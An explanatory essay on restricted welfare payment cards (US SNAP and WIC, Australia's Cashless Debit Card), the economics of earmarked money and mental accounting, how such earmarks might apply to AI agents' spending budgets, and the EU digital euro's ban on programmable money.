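Governments also restrict how people spend welfare benefits. An employee with a restricted company card can still spend their salary freely, but a welfare card may hold much of what a household has to live on. Two American food programmes set rules for individual items, while merchant category codes only distinguish between types of seller. An Australian card mostly blocked whole sellers, but it applied to 80% of a person's benefits.

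People who say that a restricted benefit card works may mean that it blocked prohibited purchases, that its holders consumed less of what was prohibited, or that their lives improved. The evidence on consumption is usually much better than the evidence on people's lives, and there is surprisingly little evidence on whether the cards blocked the purchases.

### How a till separates cola from rice

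In fiscal 2024, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, served an average of 41.7 million people a month and cost more than $100 billion for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Recipients receive benefits on an Electronic Benefits Transfer (EBT) card, which more than 261,000 authorised stores accept. Under the ordinary federal rules, the card pays for almost any food or drink sold in shops, but not for alcohol, hot prepared food or household goods.

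The shop's software applies the purchase restrictions. If a shopper in Utah, where SNAP no longer pays for soft drinks, buys $20 of eligible groceries, $6 of cola and $4 of soap, the software lets SNAP cover only the groceries, and the shopper must pay the other $10 another way.

1. The till scans the items and adds up those that the shop has marked as eligible, which come to $20.
2. The shopper uses the EBT card and enters a PIN, and the shop requests $20.
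3. The payment processor checks the PIN, the balance and the store's authorisation, and approves the $20.
4. The shopper pays the other $10 with cash or another card.

The shop's check of each item would catch a television that a grocery-only card token lets through at a supermarket. But the processor receives only the total. If the shop has mistakenly marked cola as eligible, the processor will approve a $26 total that includes it, and nobody later in the process will notice.

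### Benefits exchanged for cash

A dishonest shop can also charge a card for food it never sold. For example, it might charge $100 to a customer's EBT card, give the customer $50 in cash and keep the rest. Officials call this trafficking. The payment looks like an ordinary food purchase from an authorised grocer. *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, looks for such stores by analysing transaction data and sending undercover investigators. A store that it catches can permanently lose the right to accept the card.

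GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018) gives an official estimate that $1 billion in benefits was exchanged for cash each year, about 1.6% of what was then a $64 billion programme. GAO calculated that the amount could be anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion, so the share could have been more than 7%.

The range is wide because nobody observes trafficking directly. USDA's *Extent of SNAP Trafficking* (2021) starts with stores that investigators have examined and reweights them to resemble all authorised stores. Analysts also have to assume what share of a trafficking store's SNAP sales is fake. GAO found that this assumption came from conversations with investigators in the 1990s and that USDA had not tested it since.

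These estimates cover only sales through stores, so they exclude someone who buys groceries with the card and sells them to a neighbour. The Congressional Research Service notes that no overall fraud rate exists for recipients.

### Soft drinks and sweets

For decades, USDA did not let states stop people from buying soft drinks with SNAP benefits. It rejected Minnesota's 2003 application, partly because it thought any definition of junk food would be arbitrary, and later refused New York City and Maine. In April 2025 the Trump administration reversed this policy and invited states to apply for waivers. By the end of that year USDA had approved 18, each for an initial two years (USDA, 2025), and the first restrictions took effect on 1 January 2026.

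USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* lists 23 states with approved waivers. Restrictions are in force in 12 of them, and Nebraska's begin on 1 January 2027 (Blake, 2026, *SNAP benefits update*). Six more states have start dates between February 2027 and February 2028. Courts have stopped the waivers of the remaining four.

The states define the barred items differently.

| State | What SNAP can't buy | Start |
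|---|---|---|
| Utah | Soft drinks | January 2026 |
| Florida | Soda, energy drinks, candy, prepared desserts | April 2026 |
| Arkansas | Soda, energy drinks, candy, and fruit or vegetable drinks with less than 50% juice, among others | July 2026 |
| Montana | Energy drinks, candy, prepared desserts, and drinks with more than 10 grams of sugar per 8 ounces | November 2026 |
| Hawaii | Soft drinks with more than 10 grams of sugar per serving | April 2027 |

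A 12-ounce can of lightly sweetened soda with 12 grams of sugar, sold as one serving, will be over Hawaii's limit. The same can is under Montana's limit because it has only 8 grams of sugar per 8 ounces.

Shops have to decide whether each product is allowed under these definitions. *SNAP Restriction Waivers*, from the convenience store trade association NACS, reports that more than 650,000 food and drink products need classifying and that shops have had to update tills and shelf labels and train staff. The Washington Examiner's *SNAP recipients in five states will be banned from using assistance* gives three trade groups' estimate that the changes could cost retailers $1.6 billion at first and $759 million a year afterwards. The initial cost would average about $6,100 per authorised store. The trade groups opposed the waivers and had reason to estimate high, but a chain that operates in several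 states does have to maintain several versions of the list.

The definition of food is also the main legal problem. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for five recipients from Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia in *Aragon v. Rollins* (2026). According to Covington's *Federal District Court Vacates USDA SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* (2026), the court did so because Congress had defined "food" and had not authorised USDA to change the definition, and because USDA had not given the 30 days' public notice its own rules require for such projects.

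USDA approved a new waiver for Nebraska in November. Sanders (2026) reports in *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* that the recipients' lawyers have asked the court to block new approvals in the five states, and that a separate class action challenges the waivers in 18 other states.

### What the restrictions changed

*The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026) uses shopping receipts up to June 2026 from about 15,000 SNAP households to compare the first ten states with restrictions to the rest of the country.

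Purchases of barred drinks fell by 43.6% on receipts where the shopper used an EBT card. The remaining purchases were not necessarily charged to the card, because the data record one payment method for a whole receipt. A shopper who paid for rice with the card and cola with cash still counts as having bought cola in an EBT transaction. Allcott and colleagues found no data on enforcement. Retailers have a 90-day grace period before USDA sends undercover shoppers to try to buy barred items, but purchases dropped immediately, so most shops probably didn't wait to enforce the restrictions.

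**Consumption.** Households' total purchases of the barred drinks from shops fell by 12.4%, or about 34 cans per person a year. *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano Rojas, 2026) used a different set of receipts and found a 13% fall in soda purchases. Standard economic theory predicts a smaller fall, because most recipients could have kept buying the drinks with their own money.

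In states that barred only certain kinds of sugary drinks, households made up as much as 39% of the lost calories with other sugary drinks and juices that SNAP still covered. Allcott and colleagues found no increase in soda bought at fast-food restaurants, and their data were too imprecise to show whether households bought fewer calories overall.

Nobody has yet measured an effect of these restrictions on health. Allcott and colleagues used a model to predict that a national ban on buying sugary drinks with SNAP would reduce the average adult recipient's weight by 0.27 pounds and the risk of developing type 2 diabetes over ten years by 2.5%. Those predictions depend on other studies' estimates of how sugary drinks affect people. Many of those estimates did not come from experiments or anything close to them. In *SNAP Food Restrictions May Help or Hurt* (2026), Ver Ploeg, Guthrie and Heflin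 doubt that researchers will ever establish the effects on diet and health.

### Feeling judged at the till

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed recipients before and after the restrictions began. Recipients in the affected states became more likely to say they felt judged when they paid with SNAP, and that their state's policies were disrespectful and took away personal freedom. The increases were small, between 0.13 and 0.22 points on five-point scales. Before the restrictions, the average recipient in those states reported feeling judged a little more often than "rarely".

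In a later version of the study, Allcott and colleagues used surveys to put a money value on the stigma. They estimated that national restrictions would cause stigma costing $430 million to $660 million a year across tens of millions of recipients. Recipients would gain an estimated $340 million from cutting back on the restricted drinks, which many already think they drink too much of, so the policy would harm them on balance. It would still benefit society as a whole by saving $800 million a year in public health care costs.

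The overall gain would then be $480 million to $710 million a year, before subtracting what shops spend on enforcement. If the trade groups' estimate of $759 million a year is even roughly right, enforcement costs would cancel out most or all of the gain. The trade groups' figure also covers restrictions on sweets and other foods, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, but the cost of checking items is clearly large enough to matter.

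Other complaints are about purchases that should have gone through. Bread for the World's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers Generate Confusion and Pushback from Participants* (2026) describes confusion among shoppers and retailers. Blake mentions critics' concern for people with conditions such as diabetes, who may need particular foods. Someone whose blood sugar is too low may need a sugary drink quickly, and the till cannot detect that. Colorado's revised plan exempts chocolate milk, baby formula and some meal-replacement drinks, which would prevent some wrongful refusals but make the list longer.

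Defenders of the restrictions base their case on what the money is for. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, wrote after the ruling that taxpayers "shouldn't subsidize junk food and drinks at the expense of American health" (Grocery Dive, 2026). AEI's *SNAP Prioritizes Nutrition in New Administration* argues that people should be free to eat and drink what they like, but that money meant for nutrition shouldn't pay for products linked to obesity and chronic disease. Recipients can still buy soda with other money, but this matters little to households that have hardly any.

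Some recipients want the limits. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, 18% of recipients strongly supported restrictions and 28% strongly opposed them, compared with 34% and 11% of other people. About 60% of recipients said they drink soft drinks more often than they should. This is a good argument for offering people a limit they can switch on themselves, but a weaker one for imposing a limit on everybody, including people who have the habit under control.

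### WIC's list of approved products

The Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children (WIC) pays only for approved foods, whereas SNAP pays for any food that isn't specifically excluded. Each state keeps a list of approved products by barcode, based on federal standards such as a maximum amount of sugar in breakfast cereal. Most of the benefit comes as monthly quantities of food, such as 36 ounces of cereal, instead of dollars.

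A WIC till checks both the barcode and how much of that food the family has left. Unintended purchases are much less likely to pass this check than SNAP's, but it also refuses reasonable purchases more often. If a family has 12 ounces of cereal left and the approved box on the shelf contains 18, WIC won't pay for the box. The till also rejects a healthy new cereal until the state adds its barcode to the approved list, and it may reject a familiar cereal if the maker has changed the packaging.

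Texas introduced electronic WIC cards in the 2000s, which made it harder for shops to overcharge the programme. In a 2020 study, Katherine Meckel found that some small shops stopped accepting WIC after the change and that fewer eligible women took part.

Narrow lists can also be dangerous when supplies run short. States usually choose one manufacturer to supply most of WIC's infant formula in return for large rebates. When Abbott, the supplier in many states, closed a factory in early 2022, families could not find their approved brand in stores. They could not use their benefits to buy another brand until emergency waivers expanded the lists.

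There is reasonable evidence that WIC's rules change what families consume. In 2009 the programme cut its juice allowances. In a study of shoppers at a New England supermarket chain, Andreyeva and colleagues (2013) found that WIC households then bought about a quarter less juice in total, because they used other money to replace only part of the lost allowance. The effect on children's health is less clear. Obesity among young children in WIC fell from 15.9% in 2010 to 14.5% in 2014, but the juice allowance was one of many things that changed in those years.

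People seem to resent WIC's list of approved foods less than SNAP's new restrictions, perhaps because WIC has always provided particular foods for pregnant women and small children. Few families depend on WIC for most of their groceries, and many also receive SNAP.

### Australia's Cashless Debit Card

Blocking transactions at certain businesses is simpler than blocking certain products. In 2012 the US Congress required states to stop people from accessing cash welfare electronically at casinos, liquor stores and strip clubs. Australia applied the same idea to most of a recipient's welfare income with its Cashless Debit Card, which began in Ceduna, South Australia, in March 2016 and later spread to several other regions.

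In the original trial areas, 80% of a recipient's welfare payments went onto the card and 20% into an ordinary bank account. Recipients could not use the card to buy alcohol, gambling products or certain gift cards, or to withdraw cash. In Ceduna and the East Kimberley, which joined next, the card was compulsory for nearly everyone of working age on benefits, whether or not they had ever had a problem with alcohol or gambling.

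The card could reliably refuse a payment at a betting shop or a liquor store. Blocking alcohol was harder at supermarkets and pubs that also sold food, which relied on staff to refuse the card until the government introduced software that could block individual products at the till. Recipients could still spend the other 20% on alcohol, and some people traded goods or the use of a card for cash. The ban on cash also unintentionally blocked purchases such as second-hand furniture, food at a market stall, or a child's share of the cost of a school outing.

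The official 2017 evaluation of the first trial, by the consultancy ORIMA Research, relied heavily on participants' own reports. Of those who had drunk alcohol before the trial, 41% said they now drank less often, and 48% of gamblers said they gambled less. People may tell an interviewer what they think the government wants to hear, especially when the government controls their income. But 32% of participants said the trial had made their lives worse overall, while 23% said it had made them better.

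The Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that monitoring and evaluation of the card had been inadequate, which made it difficult to say whether social harm had fallen. A second evaluation, by the University of Adelaide in 2021, found signs of less drinking but could not separate the card's effect from the effects of other alcohol policies. In 2022, when the card had been running for six years, the Audit Office reported that the responsible agencies had still not demonstrated that the programme was meeting its objectives.

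An older Australian scheme suggests that programs restricting how people spend their benefits can do harm. Income management began in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory in 2007 and reserved half of people's benefits for essentials. The government introduced it community by community, so Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2022) could compare babies whose mothers were affected at different times. They found that it reduced average birthweight by about 85 grams. One possible explanation is that families had trouble getting their money while officials were setting up the scheme, in which case the administration would have caused the harm rather than the spending restrictions.

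Some Aboriginal leaders in Ceduna and the East Kimberley backed the Cashless Debit Card trial because alcohol was harming their communities. Other residents described the card as humiliating because it showed every cashier that the holder was on benefits. The leaders' support was a better reason for a trial than a distant minister's opinion, but it did not mean that the people whose money was restricted had consented.

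Parliament abolished the card in 2022, and it stopped working in March 2023. Compulsory income management continues, mainly in the Northern Territory, with a newer SmartCard. The SmartCard usually restricts half of a person's payments instead of 80%, but it bars tobacco and pornography as well as alcohol and gambling.

### When a rule depends on the item

SNAP and WIC enforce rules about items without telling a bank what anyone bought. The shop checks the basket against a list of allowed items and needs to share only the total. This is good for privacy, and it solves a problem that card networks and stablecoin wallets have mostly not addressed.

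Restricting a card to certain products depends on having power over the stores. The government can require every store that wants SNAP customers to sort its products, and can send undercover buyers to check. A person who gives an AI agent 200 dollars for groceries can't do either. They could have ordinary software look up each barcode before the agent pays and compare the receipt afterwards, but they would be relying on the seller's description. American Express's planned check of shopping carts would have the same weakness unless somebody audits the sellers.

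Whoever writes the rule must also choose which mistakes to accept. A list of banned items lets the spender switch to similar items that aren't listed, as SNAP households did with fruit drinks, while a list of approved items blocks good purchases whenever it is out of date. An approved list looks more suitable for an AI agent than for a parent at a busy checkout, because the agent can ask its principal about an unlisted product and wait for the answer. The agent would still need a fast way to get a substitute approved when the usual product runs out, which WIC families did not have during the infant formula shortage.

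## Whether earmarked money changes what is bought

Households bought fewer soft drinks when SNAP stopped paying for them, but standard economic theory predicts no change for households that could have bought them with their own money. The argument goes back to economist Herman Southworth's 1945 analysis of food subsidies, and it applies to any spender with both restricted and unrestricted money, including an AI agent.

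### When an earmark binds

Suppose a principal gives a research agent 500 dollars for anything its task requires and another 200 dollars that can buy only data. Call the open money *M*, the earmarked money *E* and the amount the agent spends on data *D*. If the agent uses the earmarked money first, it has this much left for everything else:

M − max(0, D − E).

Suppose an agent has 500 dollars of open money and 200 dollars earmarked for data. If it spends at least 200 dollars on data, it can spend the rest of the 700 dollars on other things, just as it could if all the money were open. If it spends less than 200 dollars on data, it still has only 500 dollars for other things. The earmark is therefore equivalent to a 500-dollar cap on everything except data. It constrains the agent only if the agent would have spent less than 200 dollars on data when given 700 dollars of open money.

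Take one agent that would choose to spend 40% of any budget on data, and another that would choose 20%.

| Money available | Data spending, 40% agent | Data spending, 20% agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 open | $200 | $100 |
| $700 open | $280 | $140 |
| $500 open and $200 for data | $280 | $200 |

The earmark doesn't change what the 40% agent buys. The agent spends the 200 earmarked dollars and 80 dollars of open money on data, which leaves 420 dollars for other things, just as it would with 700 open dollars. Its expense report will correctly show that all the earmarked money went on data. But data spending rose by only 80 dollars, and the other 120 dollars in effect paid for something else.

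The earmark binds for the 20% agent, which would have chosen 140 dollars' worth of data but must now buy 200 dollars' worth or leave some of the money unused. Its data spending rises by only 100 dollars, because the earmarked money also replaces the 100 open dollars it was already spending on data.

### What households did with food benefits

Most SNAP households are like the 40% agent. In one survey, 84% spent at least as much on food at home as they received in benefits. Low-income households spend only about 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash on food, so if these households treated benefits as cash, the benefits should raise their food spending only slightly.

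Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, tested this with the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of a large American grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. The chain's payment records showed when a household began to use SNAP. People often join SNAP after losing income or having a child, so simply comparing recipients with other shoppers would be misleading. Hastings and Shapiro used three other comparisons.

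- **Joining SNAP.** They followed 24,456 households that had gone at least six months without SNAP and then used it for at least six months. The average household received just over $200 a month, and its spending on eligible food rose by about $110. There had been very little trend in food spending beforehand.
- **Leaving SNAP.** States often approve benefits for periods that are multiples of six months, so many households leave at those points for administrative reasons. Average benefits fell by about $12 more in those months than in the next, and food spending fell by $6 to $7 more.
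- **Changes in the law.** Congress raised benefits in 2008 and 2009. Food spending rose by 53 cents for each extra dollar.

All three comparisons suggest that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each benefit dollar on additional food. Hastings and Shapiro used changes in petrol prices to see what the same households did with cash. When prices rose in 2007, the households that bought the most petrol spent almost $100 a month more on it but did not noticeably cut back on food. The estimated effect of an extra dollar of cash on food spending was close to zero, with an upper bound of about 10 cents.

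The earmark itself doesn't explain this difference. Among households whose usual food spending exceeded their benefits by at least $100 a month, the effect was still 58 cents.

The data came from one chain, so the result could reflect recipients moving their shopping there from other stores. Hastings and Shapiro calculate that the chain's share of a household's food spending would have to rise by about 15 percentage points to explain the result. In a separate national panel, the estimated increase was about one point for people who mainly shop at grocery stores.

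SNAP increased food spending much more than cash would have, but 40 to 50 cents of each benefit dollar replaced money that households would have spent on food anyway.

### Mental accounts

Hastings and Shapiro's explanation is mental accounting, the tendency to sort money by purpose and be reluctant to move it between purposes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people were less willing to replace a lost theatre ticket than to buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. The loss is the same in both cases, but replacing the ticket makes the play seem twice as expensive.

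In Hastings and Shapiro's model, a household's target for food spending is the share of cash income it usually spends on food plus all of its SNAP benefits, and spending less than the target feels bad. The model predicts that a benefit dollar adds 59 cents to food spending, compared with 15 cents if this feeling is left out. Making the household more impatient does not change the 15-cent prediction. Hastings and Shapiro set the strength of the feeling so that the model would match observed spending, so the match is weak evidence that the feeling explains it.

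Changes in how carefully people shopped are better evidence. After joining SNAP, households bought fewer cheap store-brand products and used fewer coupons, mainly when buying food that SNAP covered. The model predicts this even though Hastings and Shapiro did not fit it to those data. People apparently cared less about saving a dollar on groceries when they thought of the dollar as food money.

Organisations may do something similar. Economists call it the "flypaper effect" when governments don't treat grants as interchangeable with their other money, so the grant money sticks where it lands.

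### How well the result holds up

Other studies of food benefits disagree about how much earmarking changes what people buy. Hilary Hoynes and Diane Schanzenbach studied the original introduction of food stamps and estimated in 2009 that each dollar of stamps added 16 to 32 cents to food spending. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out that people treated the stamps as cash. Researchers who analysed the same two randomised trials, which replaced food stamps with cash, reached opposite conclusions. In Mexico, a randomised trial found no evidence that food aid increased food consumption more than an equivalent cash payment.

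The answer also depends on how many households the earmark constrains. *Assessing the Effectiveness of SNAP by Examining Extramarginal Participants* (2018) puts the effect of benefits on food spending at least ten times higher for constrained households than for others. Suppose constrained households spend a whole extra dollar on food and the rest spend 10 cents. If 16% are constrained, the average is

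0.16 × 1 + 0.84 × 0.10 ≈ 0.24,

or 24 cents, which is within Hoynes and Schanzenbach's range and requires no mental accounting. To reach 55 cents, half of all households would have to be constrained. That seems too many, and Hastings and Shapiro found the same effect after they excluded households likely to be constrained.

More recent evidence mostly supports them. In *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Hacıoğlu Hoke (2025) estimated that each extra dollar of benefits during the pandemic raised food spending by about 50 cents, with little or no change in other spending. The estimate is rough because the data don't show how much each household received. An earlier study of the 2009 increase, by Jiyoon Kim, did find a change in other spending.

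*Paternalistic Social Assistance* (Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2025) used two decades of South Carolina health records to compare food benefits (SNAP) with cash from Supplemental Security Income, a programme for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Emergency visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20 to 30% in the week after the cash arrived, but did not change after SNAP payments. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the cash payments, which were about four times as large.

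An earmark that prevents spending on alcohol can also prevent spending on useful things such as medicine. SNAP doesn't cover medicine, but the cash helped people buy it. First prescriptions for new conditions rose by 20 to 40% in the week after the cash payment and did not rise after SNAP payments.

Before the soft-drink restrictions, *SNAP Eligible Products and Behavioral Demand* (2023) predicted that excluding soda from SNAP would reduce soda purchases by 18%. Without mental accounting, its model predicted no effect on households for whom SNAP is equivalent to cash. Purchases fell by 12 to 13% after the restrictions, which was less than predicted but much easier to explain with mental accounting than without it.

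### Do language models have mental accounts?

Earmarks change what people buy partly because people don't treat money as fungible. A spender that optimised across all its budgets would undo much of this effect. In Hastings and Shapiro's study, households that received a $200 food benefit spent about $110 more on food, while a household that treated the benefit as cash would have spent at most about $20 more.

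An agent could do the same without deceiving anyone. If its principal asks it to make the best use of 700 dollars, the obvious approach is to pay for data from the restricted budget first and save the unrestricted money for everything else. Ordinary accounting software could do this too.

Current language models, however, are imperfect optimisers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of research on how models make purchases, places their behaviour between human bias and economic rationality and reports that how rational they appear depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

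*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts the theatre-ticket experiment by asking a model whether it would still make an investment after different kinds of loss. But models' training data probably includes descriptions of the original experiment, so unfamiliar purchases make a better test.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. The shopper paid with a birthday gift card in some prompts and from an ordinary bank account in others. The shopper could keep any unspent amount in both cases, so the source of the money should have made little difference. On average, the models chose the premium version 36% more often with the gift card.

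Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to such details. Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of context, including the source of payment. Across all five, the largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, while the larger Qwen models were less sensitive than the smaller ones. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce their sensitivity, and increased it for two of the four.

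This looks like mental accounting, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring the user's preferences from the context. The models were advising a shopper, and someone who mentions a birthday gift card may want a treat. A model that makes this inference could still manage its own budgets as one pool.

Models also seem to copy human attitudes to money. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both older models, that people preferred one of two invented currencies of equal value. The models then chose between a fixed payment in one currency and a lottery that would pay 10 units of one or the other. They chose the fixed payment more often when it was in the currency people preferred. This preference weakened as the fixed payment fell from 10 units to 5, because following it meant giving up more money.

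If an agent respects an earmark only because it imitates people, it may stop doing so when the cost is high. The most direct test would be to give a model open and earmarked budgets at the same time, which neither experiment did.

A large budget can also encourage needless spending. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) includes 72 tasks that an agent can solve with cheap evidence. All three models tested on them spent more as their budgets grew. With the largest budget, Gemini used unnecessary deep research on 19.4% of the tasks. An agent with money left in an earmarked budget might likewise buy data it doesn't need.

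These results suggest that an earmark may influence some agents for the same reasons it influences people. But a principal shouldn't rely on this effect, because a new model or a reworded prompt could remove it even if the payment system stays the same.

### Making the earmark bind

An earmark can change what an agent buys even without mental accounting if the agent has no other way to pay. Households usually have wages or savings as well as benefits, but a principal can give an agent a wallet that contains only 200 dollars, earmarked for data. *M* is then zero, and the earmark binds whenever the agent would have spent any of the money on something else. If the agent also can't borrow or resell what it buys, the earmark restricts it much more tightly than SNAP restricts a household.

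The principal doesn't have to remove all the open money. The earmark starts to bind on the 40% agent once its open budget falls below 300 dollars, because

0.40 × (300 + 200) = 200.

With less open money than that, the agent would spend less than 200 dollars on data if the whole budget were open. A principal rarely knows the agent's preferred share in advance, but could estimate it by letting the agent do similar tasks with an open budget and recording what it buys.

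An earmark limits what a capable agent buys only if several conditions are met, and most of these are harder to meet when agents trade with one another.

| Condition | What can change when agents trade |
|---|---|
| The agent has little or no open money | It can earn more by selling its work |
| It cannot resell or exchange what it buys | Other agents may want the same goods |
| It cannot borrow or pay far in advance | Sellers may offer credit or prepaid accounts |
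| The payment check matches the intended purpose | A seller may combine data with other services |
| The limit covers every account and copy the agent can use | A trading partner has a separate budget |

Borrowing and paying in advance let an agent move spending between periods. An agent that uses this month's earmarked money to buy next month's data can spend more of next month's open budget on other things. An expiry date on the earmarked money doesn't prevent this unless the data must also be used by that date.

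Agents can weaken earmarks by trading what they buy, even if all their money is earmarked. Suppose one agent has 200 dollars for data and another has 200 dollars for computing power, and each would rather have some of what the other can buy. If they can trade their purchases, they can act as if they shared a budget, while each payment stays within its own limit. The earmark for data would then constrain the pair only if together they wanted less than 200 dollars' worth of data.

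Earmarks have some effect because exchanging restricted money or goods usually has a cost. The 20% agent has 60 dollars more for data than it would choose to spend. If it bought data with that money and resold it for 70 cents on the dollar, it would get 42 dollars it could spend on anything and lose 18. People who exchange food benefits for cash also lose part of the value, and they risk punishment. Agents might find buyers and agree on prices with much less effort, so a restriction that works because exchange is inconvenient for people could be weaker for agents.

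Data is particularly easy to resell because the seller can keep a copy. Unlike a household that sells its groceries, an agent that sells a dataset can still use it to finish its report. The wallet can't prevent this, since the original purchase was permitted. The principal could instead keep the data on a system where the agent can run calculations but not copy the files.

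## The digital euro and the objection to programmable money

An owner can restrict an agent's wallet because the money is theirs, and a government can attach conditions to a benefit because it funds the benefit. Rules on what people may do with money they have earned are much harder to justify, and fear of them has shaped the debate about CBDCs. The European Union plans to ban such rules in the law that would create a digital euro, a CBDC that people could use in shops, online and to pay one another. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks would issue it, while banks and other payment companies would run the accounts.

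### How the ban came about

In late 2020 the ECB asked the public what they wanted from a digital euro. More than 8,000 people and organisations replied, and 43% put privacy first. The respondents had volunteered and nearly half were from Germany, so the survey was not representative, but it showed the ECB that opposition would come from concerns about privacy.

On 16 January 2023 the finance ministers of the euro countries said that a digital euro should always be interchangeable with other euros at face value, and so could not be programmable money. A week later Fabio Panetta, then a member of the ECB's Executive Board, told a committee of the European Parliament that the ECB would not limit where, when or to whom people could pay. He argued that a digital euro with such limits would in effect be a voucher, and that issuing vouchers is not a central bank's job.

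Panetta's argument is partly about keeping the currency uniform, which was also the aim of Singapore's wrapper. This is a good reason for a central bank not to issue restricted money, but it doesn't justify stopping a bank, an employer or a parent from restricting how someone spends ordinary euros.

The European Commission's June 2023 bill on the digital euro distinguishes programmable money from conditional payments. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)369* (2023), the bill defines programmable money as "units of digital money with an intrinsic logic" that restricts each unit's "full fungibility". It defines a conditional payment as one "instructed automatically upon fulfilment of pre-defined conditions" that the payer and payee have agreed on. Article 24 lets the ECB support conditional payments, for example by reserving money for them in advance, but also states that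 the digital euro "shall not be programmable money."

### Where the line runs

A tenant might arrange for 900 digital euros to go to the landlord on the first of each month. That is a conditional payment, and the landlord receives ordinary digital euros. If the landlord could spend those euros only on repairs, they would be programmable money.

Member states' governments gave more detail when they agreed their position in December 2025. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025) describes programmable money as units that can buy only certain goods or services, or that stop working after a deadline. Its examples of conditional payments include standing orders and machines that pay for their own spare parts or buy electricity when it is cheap.

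These definitions work well for rent, but a restricted benefit is harder to classify. A government could try to provide 200 digital euros for food in three ways.

- It could issue euros that only grocers can receive. The ban clearly covers this.
- It could pay ordinary digital euros into a special account and have the account's provider refuse payments to anyone but a grocer. No unit of money carries a rule, so the 2023 definition doesn't seem to cover this.
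- It could keep the money and pay the grocer automatically whenever the recipient buys food. The government is then the payer and the grocer the payee, and both have agreed to the conditions. The recipient, whose choices the conditions restrict, is neither.

The shopper would face the same refusals under each arrangement. The Council seems to have noticed the problem, because its text adds that conditional payments should not turn the digital euro into programmable money "as object or effect". That wording could cover the second and third arrangements, but it is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a prohibition on its own.

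### The law in December 2026

The ban has been less controversial than the rest of the bill. Fernando Navarrete Rojas, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the bill, wanted a much smaller project. His draft report, *Establishment of the digital euro* (2025), put an offline version first and removed payments between machines from the bill's list of future uses. He also proposed that the ECB could launch an online version only if no private payment system already covered Europe. He later dropped that condition, as Pitz (2026) reports in *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro*.

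On 23 June 2026, the European Parliament's economic committee adopted its position on the digital euro by 43 votes to 14, with one abstention (European Parliament, *Digital euro*, 2026). The digital euro would still not be programmable money, according to PPC Land's *MEPs cap digital euro holdings and force 24 month rollout*. The committee also recommended that the law's stated aims include people's freedom to choose how they pay (European Parliament, *Establishment of the digital euro*, 2026). Three political groups challenged the decision to open negotiations, but the full Parliament backed it on 9 July by 416 votes to 169. *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (Bonini, 2026) gives 13 July as the start of the talks.

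The talks have not yet produced a law. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026) reports that a session of more than 14 hours ended without a deal at 4.30 am on 19 November. The negotiators also discussed how much shops should pay and how to divide the costs, but the unresolved point was whether people sanctioned by non-EU countries should have access to digital euro services if the EU does not recognise those sanctions.

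This question came up because the United States has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, has described losing the use of bank cards and online services while living in Europe. The committee's position includes rules against the effects of US sanctions, according to Sky TG24's *Euro digitale, dalle norme anti-Usa ai servizi base gratis* (2026). The Council's version requires payment companies to check their customers against the EU's own list at least once a day, but it appears to leave them free to comply with other sanctions, which could include American ones.

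A ban on programmable money would not help such a judge. Even if every digital euro were fungible, the judge could not pay, because no company would provide an account. Being unable to pay at all is worse for the judge than a rule against buying beer.

Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reported in November that Brussels had pledged to agree the law by the end of the year. Coinlabs gives 2029 as the target for a possible first issue if the law passes in time, though the ECB's Governing Council would still have to approve it. A pilot should start in the second half of 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026), the users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks, and 36 payment companies will take part. The pilot can test whether the software works, but it can't show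 how the public would react, because only central bank employees will use it, in selected shops.

### Four objections, and which of them the ban answers

Civil-liberties critics of programmable money make several objections that are often treated as one. The objections need different answers, and the legal ban addresses some much better than others.

A government with programmable money could stop people from making lawful purchases. It could limit everyone's fuel purchases to reduce driving, or block donations to a group it disliked. Defenders can reply that governments already ban and tax goods, and that people could still use cash or a bank card. That reply is reasonable as long as shops accept cash, because the bill makes digital euros exchangeable for banknotes at face value. But unlike a fuel ban, which is public and applies to everybody, a payment rule could single out a few people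 who might not know why their payments failed. Article 24 answers this objection fairly directly by forbidding money that can buy only certain things.

The surveillance objection is that nobody can enforce a rule about purchases without checking what people buy. The best reply is that the United States already enforces such rules on food benefits without a central record of everyone's groceries, although the government still has to inspect the shops.

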